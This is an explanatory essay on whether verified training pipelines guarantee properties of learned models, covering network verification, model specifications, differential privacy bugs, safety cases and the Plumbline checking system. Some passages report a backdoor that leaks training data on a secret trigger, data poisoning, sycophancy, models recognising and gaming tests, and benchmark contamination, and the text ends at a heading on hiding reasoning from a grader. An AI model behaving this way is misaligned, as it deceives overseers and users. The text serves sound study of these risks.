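Suppose the safety property forbids "clear of conflict" at any distance from 0 to 2. To check it, a solver searches for a violation, which is a distance in this range where the network's output is 0 or more. The function max(0, d − 1) equals 0 when d is at most 1, and d − 1 otherwise, so the solver checks two cases. For network A, the output in the first case is −1.1, which is below 0. In the second case it is d − 2.1, which reaches 0 only at a distance of 2.1, outside the range. Network A therefore has no violation, and the property holds for all the infinitely many distances from 0 to 2. For network B, the output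 in the second case is d − 1.9, so the solver finds a violation at 1.95.

Researchers used this approach, which Dolcetti and colleagues describe, to prove safety properties of the ACAS networks, including the rule about intruders straight ahead.

Each max operation can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. This is the main reason Reluplex, the early verification tool, was so slow on these networks. Faster methods calculate only the range of possible values at each step. In the small example, d − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so max(0, d − 1) lies between 0 and 1, and network A's output lies between −1.1 and −0.1. That is enough to prove the property without checking each case separately. In larger networks, the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so these methods raise false alarms, but they don't miss violations.

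The proof has to examine the weights because the same correct training code could produce either network. For example, training that approaches network A gradually might pass through network B, and a developer who stopped it early would get B. Dolcetti and colleagues regard this kind of verification as a one-time task unless the model changes, so developers who retrain a network have to repeat the proof.

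Checking a property can also catch some mistakes in the table. If a faulty entry gave "clear of conflict" at a distance of 1, a network that reproduced it would violate the property. But the property doesn't cover distances above 2, where only the table determines what the network should do.

### Documents of intended behaviour

AI companies now publish long documents in plain English about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Unlike a dataset, such a document covers every input in principle, because a value such as honesty applies even to questions nobody anticipated. It is also independent of training, so a model can fail to meet it. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals in training.

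*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow such documents. It divided a 2025 version of the Model Spec into 46 statements and the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution into 49. For each statement, a language model wrote test prompts, the model being tested answered them, and a third model judged whether the answers complied. In the main comparison, where the judge came from the same company as the model it judged, Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time and OpenAI's 75.9%. Google's Gemini models complied 64% of the time, but they were tested against the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022.

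These percentages do not measure how often the models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers selected prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers. The models and versions are also no longer current, and OpenAI revises its document frequently. The study is more useful for learning which statements a judge can apply. Under one statement, refusals should be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. The judges had little trouble applying it, and in one example they agreed that GPT-4.1 followed it and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not.

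Another statement requires the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When the models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges put the statement's narrow wording above its spirit, but they also blame the wording. In *spec bugs* (2025), Hollander, who works for Foretellix, a vendor of testing tools for autonomous vehicles, uses the title phrase for stated requirements that fail to capture what people want. A model that fully complied with the imminent-harm statement, as the judges read it, would withhold instructions that could save someone's life.

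The rules can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of twelve leading language models in more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between values. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, they broke their specifications 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, passages open to several interpretations, and rules too coarse to distinguish a better answer from a worse one. Models from different companies also consistently favoured different values.

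*Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this research, points out that even models trained on the same specification diverged. When principles conflict or leave a case open, the outcome depends considerably on the judgment of the people who rank the model's answers and on the training algorithm. A document like this applies to every input, but for many inputs it therefore does not determine which outputs are acceptable. Developers can reduce these cases by clarifying the passages on which models disagree, as the stress-testing researchers suggest, but each clarification is a new decision about what the company wants.

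### The dispute over specifying learned models

Stoica and colleagues argue that work with language models needs better specifications to become an engineering discipline. Car makers can combine engines, brakes and wheels from different companies, and mechanics can find a faulty part, because they know what each part should do. Stoica and colleagues trace several public failures to the lack of such specifications in systems built from language models. In one case, a Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1. A rule that rejected any offer below a minimum price would have prevented this.

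But a minimum price only specifies which sales are acceptable, not the function the model learned. Ordinary code can enforce the minimum by blocking any offer below it, but the chatbot could still invent a warranty. Stoica and colleagues themselves consider some tasks inherently ambiguous, such as writing a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style. Hollander goes further and suspects that bugs in specifications may be the biggest killer in autonomous systems. If so, a detailed specification can create false confidence.

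Their best answer is that much of the ambiguity is avoidable. Someone who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris might mean the Venice in California and the Paris in Texas, and a clarifying question from the model can settle which. They also point out that ordinary software rarely has a complete specification. The developers of text editors and databases manage with tests for the most common inputs, because a crash does little harm. *Specification Engineering*, the report of a seminar at the German research centre Dagstuhl, also calls good specifications a longstanding problem for software in general. Incompleteness is therefore not peculiar to neural networks. But they still differ from a text editor, because when the editor's specification leaves a case open, an engineer can read its code to find out what will happen.

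Kästner suggests treating a learned model as a specification, and the software that runs it as the implementation. In conventional software development, requirements engineers interview users, notice patterns in what they need, and write a specification that programmers then implement. Machine learning resembles the engineers' work because it also infers general rules from particular cases. On this view, developers should ask whether the model fits users' needs well enough, rather than whether it is correct, just as they might ask whether a specification describes the calendar that a customer actually uses.

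Pretschner, a software engineering researcher, gives the opposite classification in lecture slides from 2025. A specification describes what a function should compute, and software implements the function, either as a hand-written algorithm or as a learned model. This fits how people talk about mistakes. When the cancer model misses a tumour, they say it is wrong about the patient, and it would be odd to say that it had specified a healthy patient.

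Kästner could reply, correctly, that a specification can also be wrong if it doesn't meet the users' needs, so both sides judge the model by something outside it. But people write specifications largely so that others can read them and object before anyone relies on the product. Kästner concedes that most learned models are hard to interpret, which makes it harder to judge whether they fit. The comparison does not provide the independent standard that a correctness proof needs. It is most useful as advice to developers, who should check whether their data represent everyone affected, much as a requirements engineer makes sure to interview all the relevant people.

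A more modest approach is to check only the most important properties instead of writing a complete specification. ACAS Xu shows that this can work for a small network. Dolcetti and colleagues want such methods to be used much more widely but acknowledge the difficulties. The models in the main verification competition have at most a few million weights, whereas large language models can have hundreds of billions. For models that generate text or images, it is also harder to decide which properties to verify and to state them formally. And someone has to think of a property before anyone can check it, so a list of properties offers little protection against behavior nobody anticipated.

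A property that has not been proved can still be checked on every output while the system is in use. The course slides describe a language model that writes multiple-choice answers for a quiz. A short program can check that there are exactly four answers and that each has fewer than 15 words. A second language model can judge whether the answers are relevant to the question, provided someone checks that its judgements agree with people's. These checks catch bad outputs one at a time and show nothing about how the system will handle later inputs.

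Most tasks for which people train networks have no complete specification, but partial ones are common, including labelled examples, formal properties and published principles. A few tasks, such as solving equations, sorting numbers or compressing an existing table, have a complete one. The claim that learned functions have no specification is therefore too strong. Even when a complete specification exists, a correct pipeline does not guarantee that the network meets it, as network B illustrates.

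## Which properties of a trained model follow from its training procedure?

Some properties of a trained model follow from its training procedure, so we can know them without examining the weights. These properties are the best argument against the claim that a correct pipeline leaves the learned function unspecified.

They all depend on one rule. A verified training procedure passes on to its output those properties that are theorems about the algorithm for every dataset and random seed it admits. In the notation of the map T, such a theorem has the form

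for every admissible D and r, T(D, A, w₀, r, c) has property P.

The perceptron theorem is an example, since it holds for every dataset that some line separates with a margin. No theorem of this kind could show that a model recognises pedestrians, because the same algorithm trained on pictures of furniture would produce a model without that ability. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much we can learn about a model from properties that hold for every dataset.

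### Differential privacy

A hospital that trains a model on patient records may want to be sure that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular patient was in the data. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of this assurance. Two datasets are adjacent if they differ in one record. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

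Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that adding, removing or changing one record makes little difference to how likely any result is. The δ allows for rare failures. It has to be tiny because an algorithm could release the entire dataset with probability δ and still satisfy the definition (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024, *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*).

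Suppose an attacker guesses whether a patient's record was in the training data, and wrongly says yes for 1% of the models trained without it. If ε is 0.21 and δ is negligible, the attacker can correctly say yes for at most about 1.23% of the models trained with it, because e^0.21 is about 1.23.

The standard method, DP-SGD, modifies gradient descent by clipping each example's gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer. It then adds normally distributed noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. In the one-weight model, the derivative at w = 0 is −4 for the example (1, 2) and 4 for (1, −2), so replacing one example with the other changes the sum by 8. Substituting an example with a target of 1,000 would change it far more. If C is 1, every clipped derivative lies between −1 and 1, so no replacement can change the sum by more than 2. Noise several times larger than that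 hides most of the difference. Each step still reveals a little about the data, so the privacy loss accumulates over the training run.

Clipping limits the size of every example's gradient, so the privacy theorem covers every dataset. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, uses a proof assistant to prove that noisy gradient descent is (ε, δ)-differentially private under certain conditions on the noise, the clipping limit and the number of rounds. Sato describes the result as a rough estimate, so less noise would probably be enough. The proof covers an algorithm that adds noise to each example's gradient separately. DP-SGD normally adds noise once per batch, so a developer who uses it that way would need a different proof.

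SampCert, a library by De Medeiros and colleagues that Amazon Web Services uses in its privacy products, contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. It includes programs that generate random noise, with proofs that the noise follows the intended distribution. Ordinary noise generators calculate with rounded numbers, and attackers have exploited the rounding to break the privacy of real systems. SampCert avoids this by using exact calculations and whole-number noise. Its proofs cover the noise and the rules for combining private steps, but not a complete training pipeline.

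### How an implementation error voids the guarantee

The privacy theorem requires a certain amount of noise. If the code adds less, the theorem is still correct but does not apply to the program.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found such an error in an open-source program for private training. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. The auditors gave one image of a digit the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image in the training data and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its loss on the image was below 2.64.

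They correctly guessed that 4,922 models had seen the image and wrongly guessed that 174 others had. That is a ratio of about 28, but the claimed ε allows a ratio of only about 1.23. Even after accounting for chance, they could conclude that ε was above 2.79.

The cause was a mistake about the order of two operations. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) gives the correct and faulty versions of such a calculation:

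correct: (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise

faulty: Σ clip(gᵢ / B) + noise

Here B is the number of examples in the batch and gᵢ is the gradient for example i. Suppose that B = 4, C = 1 and one example has a gradient of 8. The correct formula clips 8 to 1 and divides by 4, so the example contributes 0.25. The faulty formula divides 8 by 4 and clips the result to 1, so the example contributes 1. If the program sets its noise for a contribution of 0.25, it then adds only a quarter of the noise it needs. The audited program used batches of 4,096 examples, so its noise was 4,096 times too small. The error triggered no warning and made the results look better, because a model learns more easily with less noise.

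Such errors are common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. One was in Opacus, Meta's library for private training, which calculates a setting from the exact number of training examples. For small datasets, that number can help reveal whether someone's record is present. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) mentions that an official example for JAX, a machine-learning framework, reused a random seed when adding noise to different groups of weights. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) audited the private training step in four recent methods and found that it can leak more than the standard analysis allows.

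An audit can disprove a privacy claim, but a model that passes may still leak its training data. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a hidden backdoor. A dishonest company could offer a model that answers ordinary queries normally but returns its training data whenever a query contains a secret digital signature. If nobody can forge the signatures, an auditor without the key has no realistic chance of discovering the backdoor by querying the model.

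Bell and colleagues conclude that someone has to verify the training procedure itself. Differential privacy concerns how likely a training algorithm is to produce different models, so a single set of finished weights cannot show whether the algorithm was private. This gives process evidence an advantage over product evidence. Bell and colleagues' method took 3 hours on a laptop to verify private training of a simple digit classifier, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. But it works only for convex losses, which have no poor local minima, and the losses of deep networks are not convex. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), it remains difficult to ensure that a trainer ran DP-SGD as claimed.

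Even a verified privacy guarantee is little evidence of what the model does. A program that ignores its data and always returns weights of zero is perfectly private, with ε = 0. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. If δ is 0, changing k records can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.21 and 250 records, the exponent is 52.5, which allows almost any change in the model. The guarantee would therefore give no useful protection against the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested.

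### Properties built into the architecture

Other guarantees come from the layout of the network and hold whatever training does. Suppose a bank wants its model never to give an applicant a lower score because of a higher income, if everything else stays the same. It can restrict every weight to be zero or positive and use activations (the fixed non-linear operations between layers) that never decrease, such as max(0, z). When one input rises, each sum in the first layer rises or stays the same, and so does each activation's output. The same holds in every later layer, so the model's output never falls. If the weights are all positive and the activations strictly increasing, the output always rises.

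The program can keep a weight from becoming negative by storing a number u and using u² as the weight, because u² is never negative however training changes u. The constants that each layer adds to its sums can have any sign, because they do not depend on the inputs.

This guarantee would hold despite a wrong gradient, a faulty optimizer or poisoned data, because even random values of u give a network with the property. It depends only on the code that runs the network, which has to use the squares and the right activations.

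In the model with two weights, the constraint rules out (3, −1), whose output falls as the second input rises. But it allows (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which all fit the training example exactly. For the input (1, 0), these three models give 1, 2 and 0.

Designers can build in other properties too. A final operation that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 keeps the output in that range. A loan model that does not receive the applicant's gender must give the same answer for a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, although other inputs may still be correlated with gender. This works when people can express the property as a restriction on the network's calculations, which nobody knows how to do for properties such as honesty.

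### Limits on tampered data

A developer may also want to know how much damage an attacker could do by altering a few training examples. For a given dataset, one can calculate a set that contains all the weights training could reach after any permitted change to the data. If every member of the set has some property, the trained model has it too, whichever permitted change the attacker made. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for calculating such a set.

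The one-weight model shows how the calculation works. Suppose it trains on four examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2, and that the loss is the average of their squared errors. An attacker may change one target to any number from −2 to 2, so the average target lies between 1 and 2. Each step replaces w with half of w plus half of the average target, which gives these limits:

| Step | Lowest possible w | Highest possible w |
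|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| limit | 1 | 2 |

After the first step, w is positive whatever the attacker does, so one mistyped −2 among the four targets can weaken the model but cannot reverse the sign of its predictions.

For a neural network, the simplest version of the method replaces each weight with an interval and carries the intervals through every calculation in training. The intervals soon become wider than necessary because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, even though the altered examples that change one weight the most are unlikely to be the worst for all the others.

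A more precise version treats all of training as one optimization problem and uses a solver on it. Sosnin and colleagues tried both versions on a classifier with 10 weights and 128 training examples, where the attacker could flip one label. The simple version took about 2 seconds and produced intervals with a total width of 339.7. The solver took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15.3. The team also tried every possible flip and found that the solver's intervals were exact, since some flip reached each end of every weight's interval.

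The larger experiments used the simple version. The team tested a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicts household electricity use, a small image network that detects abnormal retinas, and a somewhat larger one that predicts steering angles from road images. For the two image networks, they fine-tuned only the final layers and assumed that the attacker could interfere only with this fine-tuning. Half of each batch of 6,000 retinal images showed a disease that the original training had left out, and the attacker could change their labels. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could change about 600 labels per batch.

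These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the guarantees got weaker as the networks got wider or deeper. Useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot affect the order of the data, the starting weights or the settings. On handwritten digits, an older method that trains an ensemble of 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees in every test, but it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.

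Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction certified stable if no permitted tampering can change it, even if it is wrong. Certifying that it is correct also requires knowing the right answer. The method can therefore show that a model is close to what the original data would have produced, but it does not by itself show whether that model is any good.

### Bounds on the average error

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee more directly about performance. It limits the gap between a network's training error (the share of training examples it gets wrong) and its true error (the share it would get wrong among all possible examples from the same source).

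Consider a single network that someone chose before seeing the data. With n independent training examples, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every network it could have chosen. If the architecture allows N networks, the chance that the gap exceeds t for any of them is at most N · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for t gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − p, every one of the N networks satisfies

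true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/p)) / (2n)).

A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 16,000 bits, so N is 2^16,000 and ln N is about 11,090. For 99% confidence, p is 0.01 and ln(1/p) is about 4.6. With 10,000 examples, the permitted gap is

√((11,090 + 4.6) / 20,000) ≈ 0.74.

Even if the network makes no mistakes on its training examples, the bound guarantees only that it gets at most 74% of new examples wrong. Random guessing between two possible answers would get about 50% wrong. To reduce the gap between training error and error on new examples to 5 percentage points, the developer would need about 2.2 million training examples.

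The bound holds for any training algorithm, including a faulty one, because it covers every network the architecture allows. This also makes it very weak. For the Inception network in the random-label experiment, for example, it has to cover weights that only memorise. For that network's 1.65 million 16-bit weights and 50,000 training images, the formula gives an upper limit of about 13.5 on the gap, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

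A smaller class of networks gives a better bound. If training can only produce networks that fit into 500 bits under a code fixed in advance, the bound on the gap for 10,000 examples falls to about 0.13. Researchers have used compression this way to obtain bounds that guarantee language models do better than guessing.

*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bagnall and Stewart proved such bounds in a proof assistant and applied them to neural networks whose weights take a limited number of values. Tristan and colleagues verified a much simpler learner in Lean. It labels numbers as 1 up to a threshold and 0 above it, and it sets the threshold to the largest training example labelled 1.

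They proved that for any desired error rate and confidence, some number of examples is enough. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 90 examples suffice. The learner can miss that target only if no training example falls in a certain region just below the true threshold. That region contains at least 5% of all examples, so the chance that all 90 fall outside it is at most 0.95^90, or about 1%. While writing the proof, they found errors and missing details in several published explanations of this classic result. The theorem assumes that a threshold determines the correct labels, and developers of a cancer detector have no comparable rule to assume.

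Both kinds of theorem limit the average error on examples from the same source as the training data. The developers of the CoinRun network could not have learned of its flaw from such a limit, because the coin was in its usual place in every level from that source. The limit also would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, since rare failures barely affect an average. Testing the finished model on fresh examples usually gives a much tighter limit on the error, but this is product evidence, which comes from examining the model rather than its training procedure.

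### Certified training

Even certified training, which is meant to produce networks with a proven property, such as giving the same answer when an image changes slightly, only makes the network easier to certify and does not guarantee the property.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons that both compute max(0, x), and its output is the first neuron minus the second, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, a fast checker that calculates the range of values at each step would bound each neuron between 0 and 1, and so the output between −1 and 1. It could not certify that the output stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If all the weights were zero, the network would compute the same function, but the checker would calculate an output range of 0 to 0 and could certify that bound.

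Certified training adds a penalty to the loss that depends on these calculated ranges, so the optimizer favours networks like the second one. But the penalty may not become small enough for every input, and a low penalty on the training examples does not guarantee a low penalty on others, so someone still has to run the checker on the final weights. Passing that check establishes the property even if the training code was full of bugs, and a perfect training run does not make up for failing it.

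A developer could add the checker to the pipeline and have the program return only networks that pass. Every network the program returns would then provably have the property, for every dataset and seed, as the rule requires. This is a good way to build a reliable pipeline, and it resembles CompCert's use of a verified checker for register allocation. But the guarantee still comes from examining the weights, and the pipeline may never return a network.

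### Why these properties do not describe behaviour

A training program that ignores its data and always returns weights of zero shows that a procedure can provide several guarantees and still produce a useless network. The weights are private and stay the same whatever an attacker does to the data. The network's output never falls when an input rises, and any checker can easily certify that small changes to the input do not affect it. Because only one network is possible, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is about 0.015 for 10,000 examples.

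A theorem that covers every training dataset cannot establish whether a particular network labels its inputs correctly. Suppose someone swaps all the labels in a collection of cat and dog pictures and trains a second network on the result. The theorem applies to both networks, but the second learns to label cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and it can still pass a test whose labels are swapped in the same way. To determine which network is correct, we need information about the particular dataset or the finished weights, and we need to know which animals are cats.

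## What can pipeline checks contribute to a safety argument?

A company that trains a network has to decide whether to release it, even if nobody can fully specify what the network should do. In safety-critical industries, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

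A safety argument can draw on two kinds of evidence. Process evidence covers how people made the system, such as a proof about the gradient code or a record of the training data. Product evidence covers how the finished system behaves, such as test results or a proved property of the weights. Pipeline checks mostly yield process evidence, so their value depends on how strongly a good process indicates a safe product, which software engineers were debating long before large language models existed.

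### The dispute over aircraft software

Aircraft makers rely heavily on process evidence. Their main software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. For example, engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. They work this way partly because testing cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Regulators want the expected rate to be below one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flight.

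John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who has written widely on certification, points out that this approach has a very good record but nobody knows exactly why it works. The standard lists activities but leaves implicit the argument that they make the software safe. A committee of the US National Academies was more critical in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It wanted developers to state which properties their system must have, under which assumptions about its surroundings, and to give evidence that this particular system has them. The committee did not count following a good process as such evidence, but it thought a rigorous process keeps the evidence usable. A test result, for example, is of little use if nobody knows which version of the software was tested.

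Rushby has also suggested how process evidence could support a number. Call a program perfect if it will never violate its requirements in use. Verification cannot measure how often a program fails, but it can make us more confident that the program is perfect. Then

chance of failure on one use = chance that the program is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect.

Suppose experts put the first chance at 1 in 100 and tests support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the second. Multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The experts' figure is the weak point because it is a judgement that is hard to check.

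### Learning assurance and AMLAS

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted this tradition to machine learning under the name "learning assurance". Conventional assurance traces each requirement to the code, but nobody writes requirements into weights by hand. Developers following EASA's 2024 concept paper instead define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover them. They document and verify the training, then test the trained model on separate data. They verify the model again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change what the model computes. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for more formal specifications on trustworthy AI and invited comments.

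AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for working from a safety requirement on a whole system to an argument about one learned component. Habli and others at the University of York published it in 2021. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For example, if a car must stop for pedestrians at a crossing, the engineers first work out how reliably, and from what distance, the detector has to find a pedestrian. They then derive requirements for the data, such as enough pictures taken in rain or at dusk, and record why they chose the architecture and settings. After that, they verify the model on data that its developers have not seen.

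Both methods require process evidence at nearly every stage, as well as tests of the finished model. The two kinds of evidence complement each other. For example, if the records show few pictures taken at dusk, testers can check whether the model fails on such pictures.

### One claim and its premises

Suppose a company wants to claim that its model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. It randomly samples 3,000 test cases from the uses it expects, and the model passes all of them.

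If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.000998.

The bound is just under 0.1%, so the tests support the claim. A model that failed on at least 1 in 1,000 uses would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the company would need more than 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures, to support its claim.

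The calculation is only part of the safety argument, which also needs the following premises. The brackets give the main evidence for each.

- The deployed model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses.
  - The tested model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 new cases of the kind in the test.
    - It passed 3,000 independent tests. (Test results)
    - The graders would have noticed a failure. (People's review of a sample of the grades)
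    - The test cases were not in the training data. (Pipeline checks)
  - The deployed model fails no more often in real use than the tested model does on such cases.
    - The tests resemble real use. (Knowledge of the users, and observation after release)
    - The company deploys the weights that it tested, and the software that runs them works the same way. (Pipeline checks)

Pipeline checks don't support the premise about real use, and even small differences between the test set and real use can be serious. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind missing from the test set, and the model always fails on them. The test results stay the same, but the model can fail on about 1.1% of all uses, eleven times the claimed limit. The CoinRun network, for example, would have passed any number of tests with the coin on the right.

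A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot put a model in every environment and has to rely on proxies. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and lets a new model continue them. If the task involves software tools, another language model simulates their responses. A capable model can still notice inconsistencies in the simulation.

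The effect of a model knowing it is being tested on its measured failure rate is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the evaluation itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they know someone is testing them. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was helpful for comparing models. But in this case, a company that took its test failure rate as the rate in real use would have been too pessimistic.

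The argument also covers only one set of weights, so a company that retrains the model has to test again, even if only the random seed changes.

### Test cases in the training data

A model that has seen a test question and its answer during training may simply remember the answer. If 1,000 of the 3,000 test cases leaked into training, only the other 2,000 are evidence about new cases, and the upper bound rises to about 0.15%. If all of them leaked, a model that fails on 1% of new cases could still get a perfect score. Without leakage, its chance of passing all 3,000 would be less than one in ten trillion.

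An ordinary programming error can cause this. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI explain that they tried to remove from the training data any text that overlapped with their tests, but a bug made the filter miss some overlaps. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they looked for overlaps afterwards and compared the model's scores with and without the affected questions. In most cases the difference was small.

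A pipeline check could have caught the bug before training by searching for the test questions in the text the model was about to receive. Liu and Sharma's tamper-evident record would let an outsider check afterwards whether a given text was in the training data. Both checks require the person checking to know what to look for. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded versions of test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original tests, although a search for matching phrases would not have found the reworded questions.

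Researchers can also test for leakage by writing new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this.

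A company can avoid most of the difficulty by fixing the weights before writing the tests, as in the scheme of Liang and colleagues. Nobody needs to search the training data for the test cases unless the testers copy them from older material. But someone still has to make sure that the company deploys those same weights.

### Plumbline

Weights go through several conversions between training and deployment, and a mistake in any of them can give users a different model from the one the developers think they trained. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find such mistakes when training large language models. Teams there often take a model that another company has released and train it further on their own data.

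Each check in Plumbline compares one part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, the data check uses the model's official release to work out the correct tokens for every training conversation, then compares them with the tokens the training software produces. Another check fills every weight with a "not a number" marker before the software loads a model, so any weight the software skips is easy to find. To test the export, Plumbline trains for one step with a step size of zero. This should change nothing, so the exported weights must match the original ones bit for bit.

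Comparisons of gradients need some tolerance because of rounding. Plumbline computes the gradients for one training step with both the framework and a separate implementation, and the check fails if their relative difference is more than four times the measured noise. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, the difference was at most 3.44 times the noise in training with no known fault, and at least 4.35 times the noise in faulty steps that failed the check. The threshold therefore lies in a narrow gap, and a fault with a smaller effect could pass.

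Convergence checks, the last group, run the whole training recipe and test whether the run follows it and stays stable to the end. They are the checks closest to developers' usual practice of watching the loss.

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of five recently released models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent errors.

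| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens, or the choice of which tokens to learn from, differed from the official release | 12 | 11 |
| Layers gave wrong results or stopped working under some settings | 14 | 6 |
| Training failed at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Optimizer updates got lost or went to the wrong weights | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run did not continue from its saved state | 5 | 5 |
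| Converting the model changed it | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hung or did not start | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

One example involves gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released with downloadable weights. While loading it, one framework transposed a matrix in each of the model's 32 "experts", which are blocks of weights that each handle some of the tokens. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, which can change its output. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3), while its transpose turns it into (1, 2). The transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b were square, so they still had the right shape and the software raised no error.

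Training from the faulty weights started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of about 23%, and 17.08 to about one in 26 million. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 200,000 tokens would have given a loss of only about 12.2. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed the convergence checks because they test whether a run is stable, whatever the value of its loss. The team's coding agent found the fault when it read the conversion code, and the gradient check confirmed it.

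Other faults would have been harder to notice. One framework left the end-of-reply token out of the loss when it prepared conversations for GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model did not learn when to stop. In another case, the software stored the weights with too few digits, so 92% of a sample of weights that should have changed in a training step kept their old values. The loss still looked normal.

At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed the convergence checks. Those checks found 21 problems before any other part of Plumbline, but only one of these was silent. The checks against a reference found 29 of the silent problems first. So a loss curve is useful for detecting crashes and instability but often misses that the software is training the wrong thing.

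The problems do not show how common such errors are in general, because Wen and colleagues chose new models, for which the software had had little time to mature, and 28 of the 61 problems appeared in parts specific to those models. They also evaluated their own tool, although a human reviewer confirmed each problem and 42 of the 61 have been fixed or reported to the software's developers. Unlike the proofs of Lu and colleagues, Plumbline's checks cannot show that no fault remains. But they do test the proofs' assumption that the framework starts with the right model, by comparing that model with the official release.

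Plumbline cannot check a part for which it has no trusted reference, which is why the gradient check gives no verdict on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It also misses bugs in any code that a framework shares with the reference. Most questions about behaviour have no reference.

For the company with 3,000 tests, the conversion faults matter most. Two frameworks left out a table of weights when they exported Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If the company had tested the model inside the training framework and then released the export, its results would have come from a different model than the one it released. It can avoid this by testing the exported file on the software that will serve users, then comparing hashes to check that the file hasn't changed since.

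### Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader

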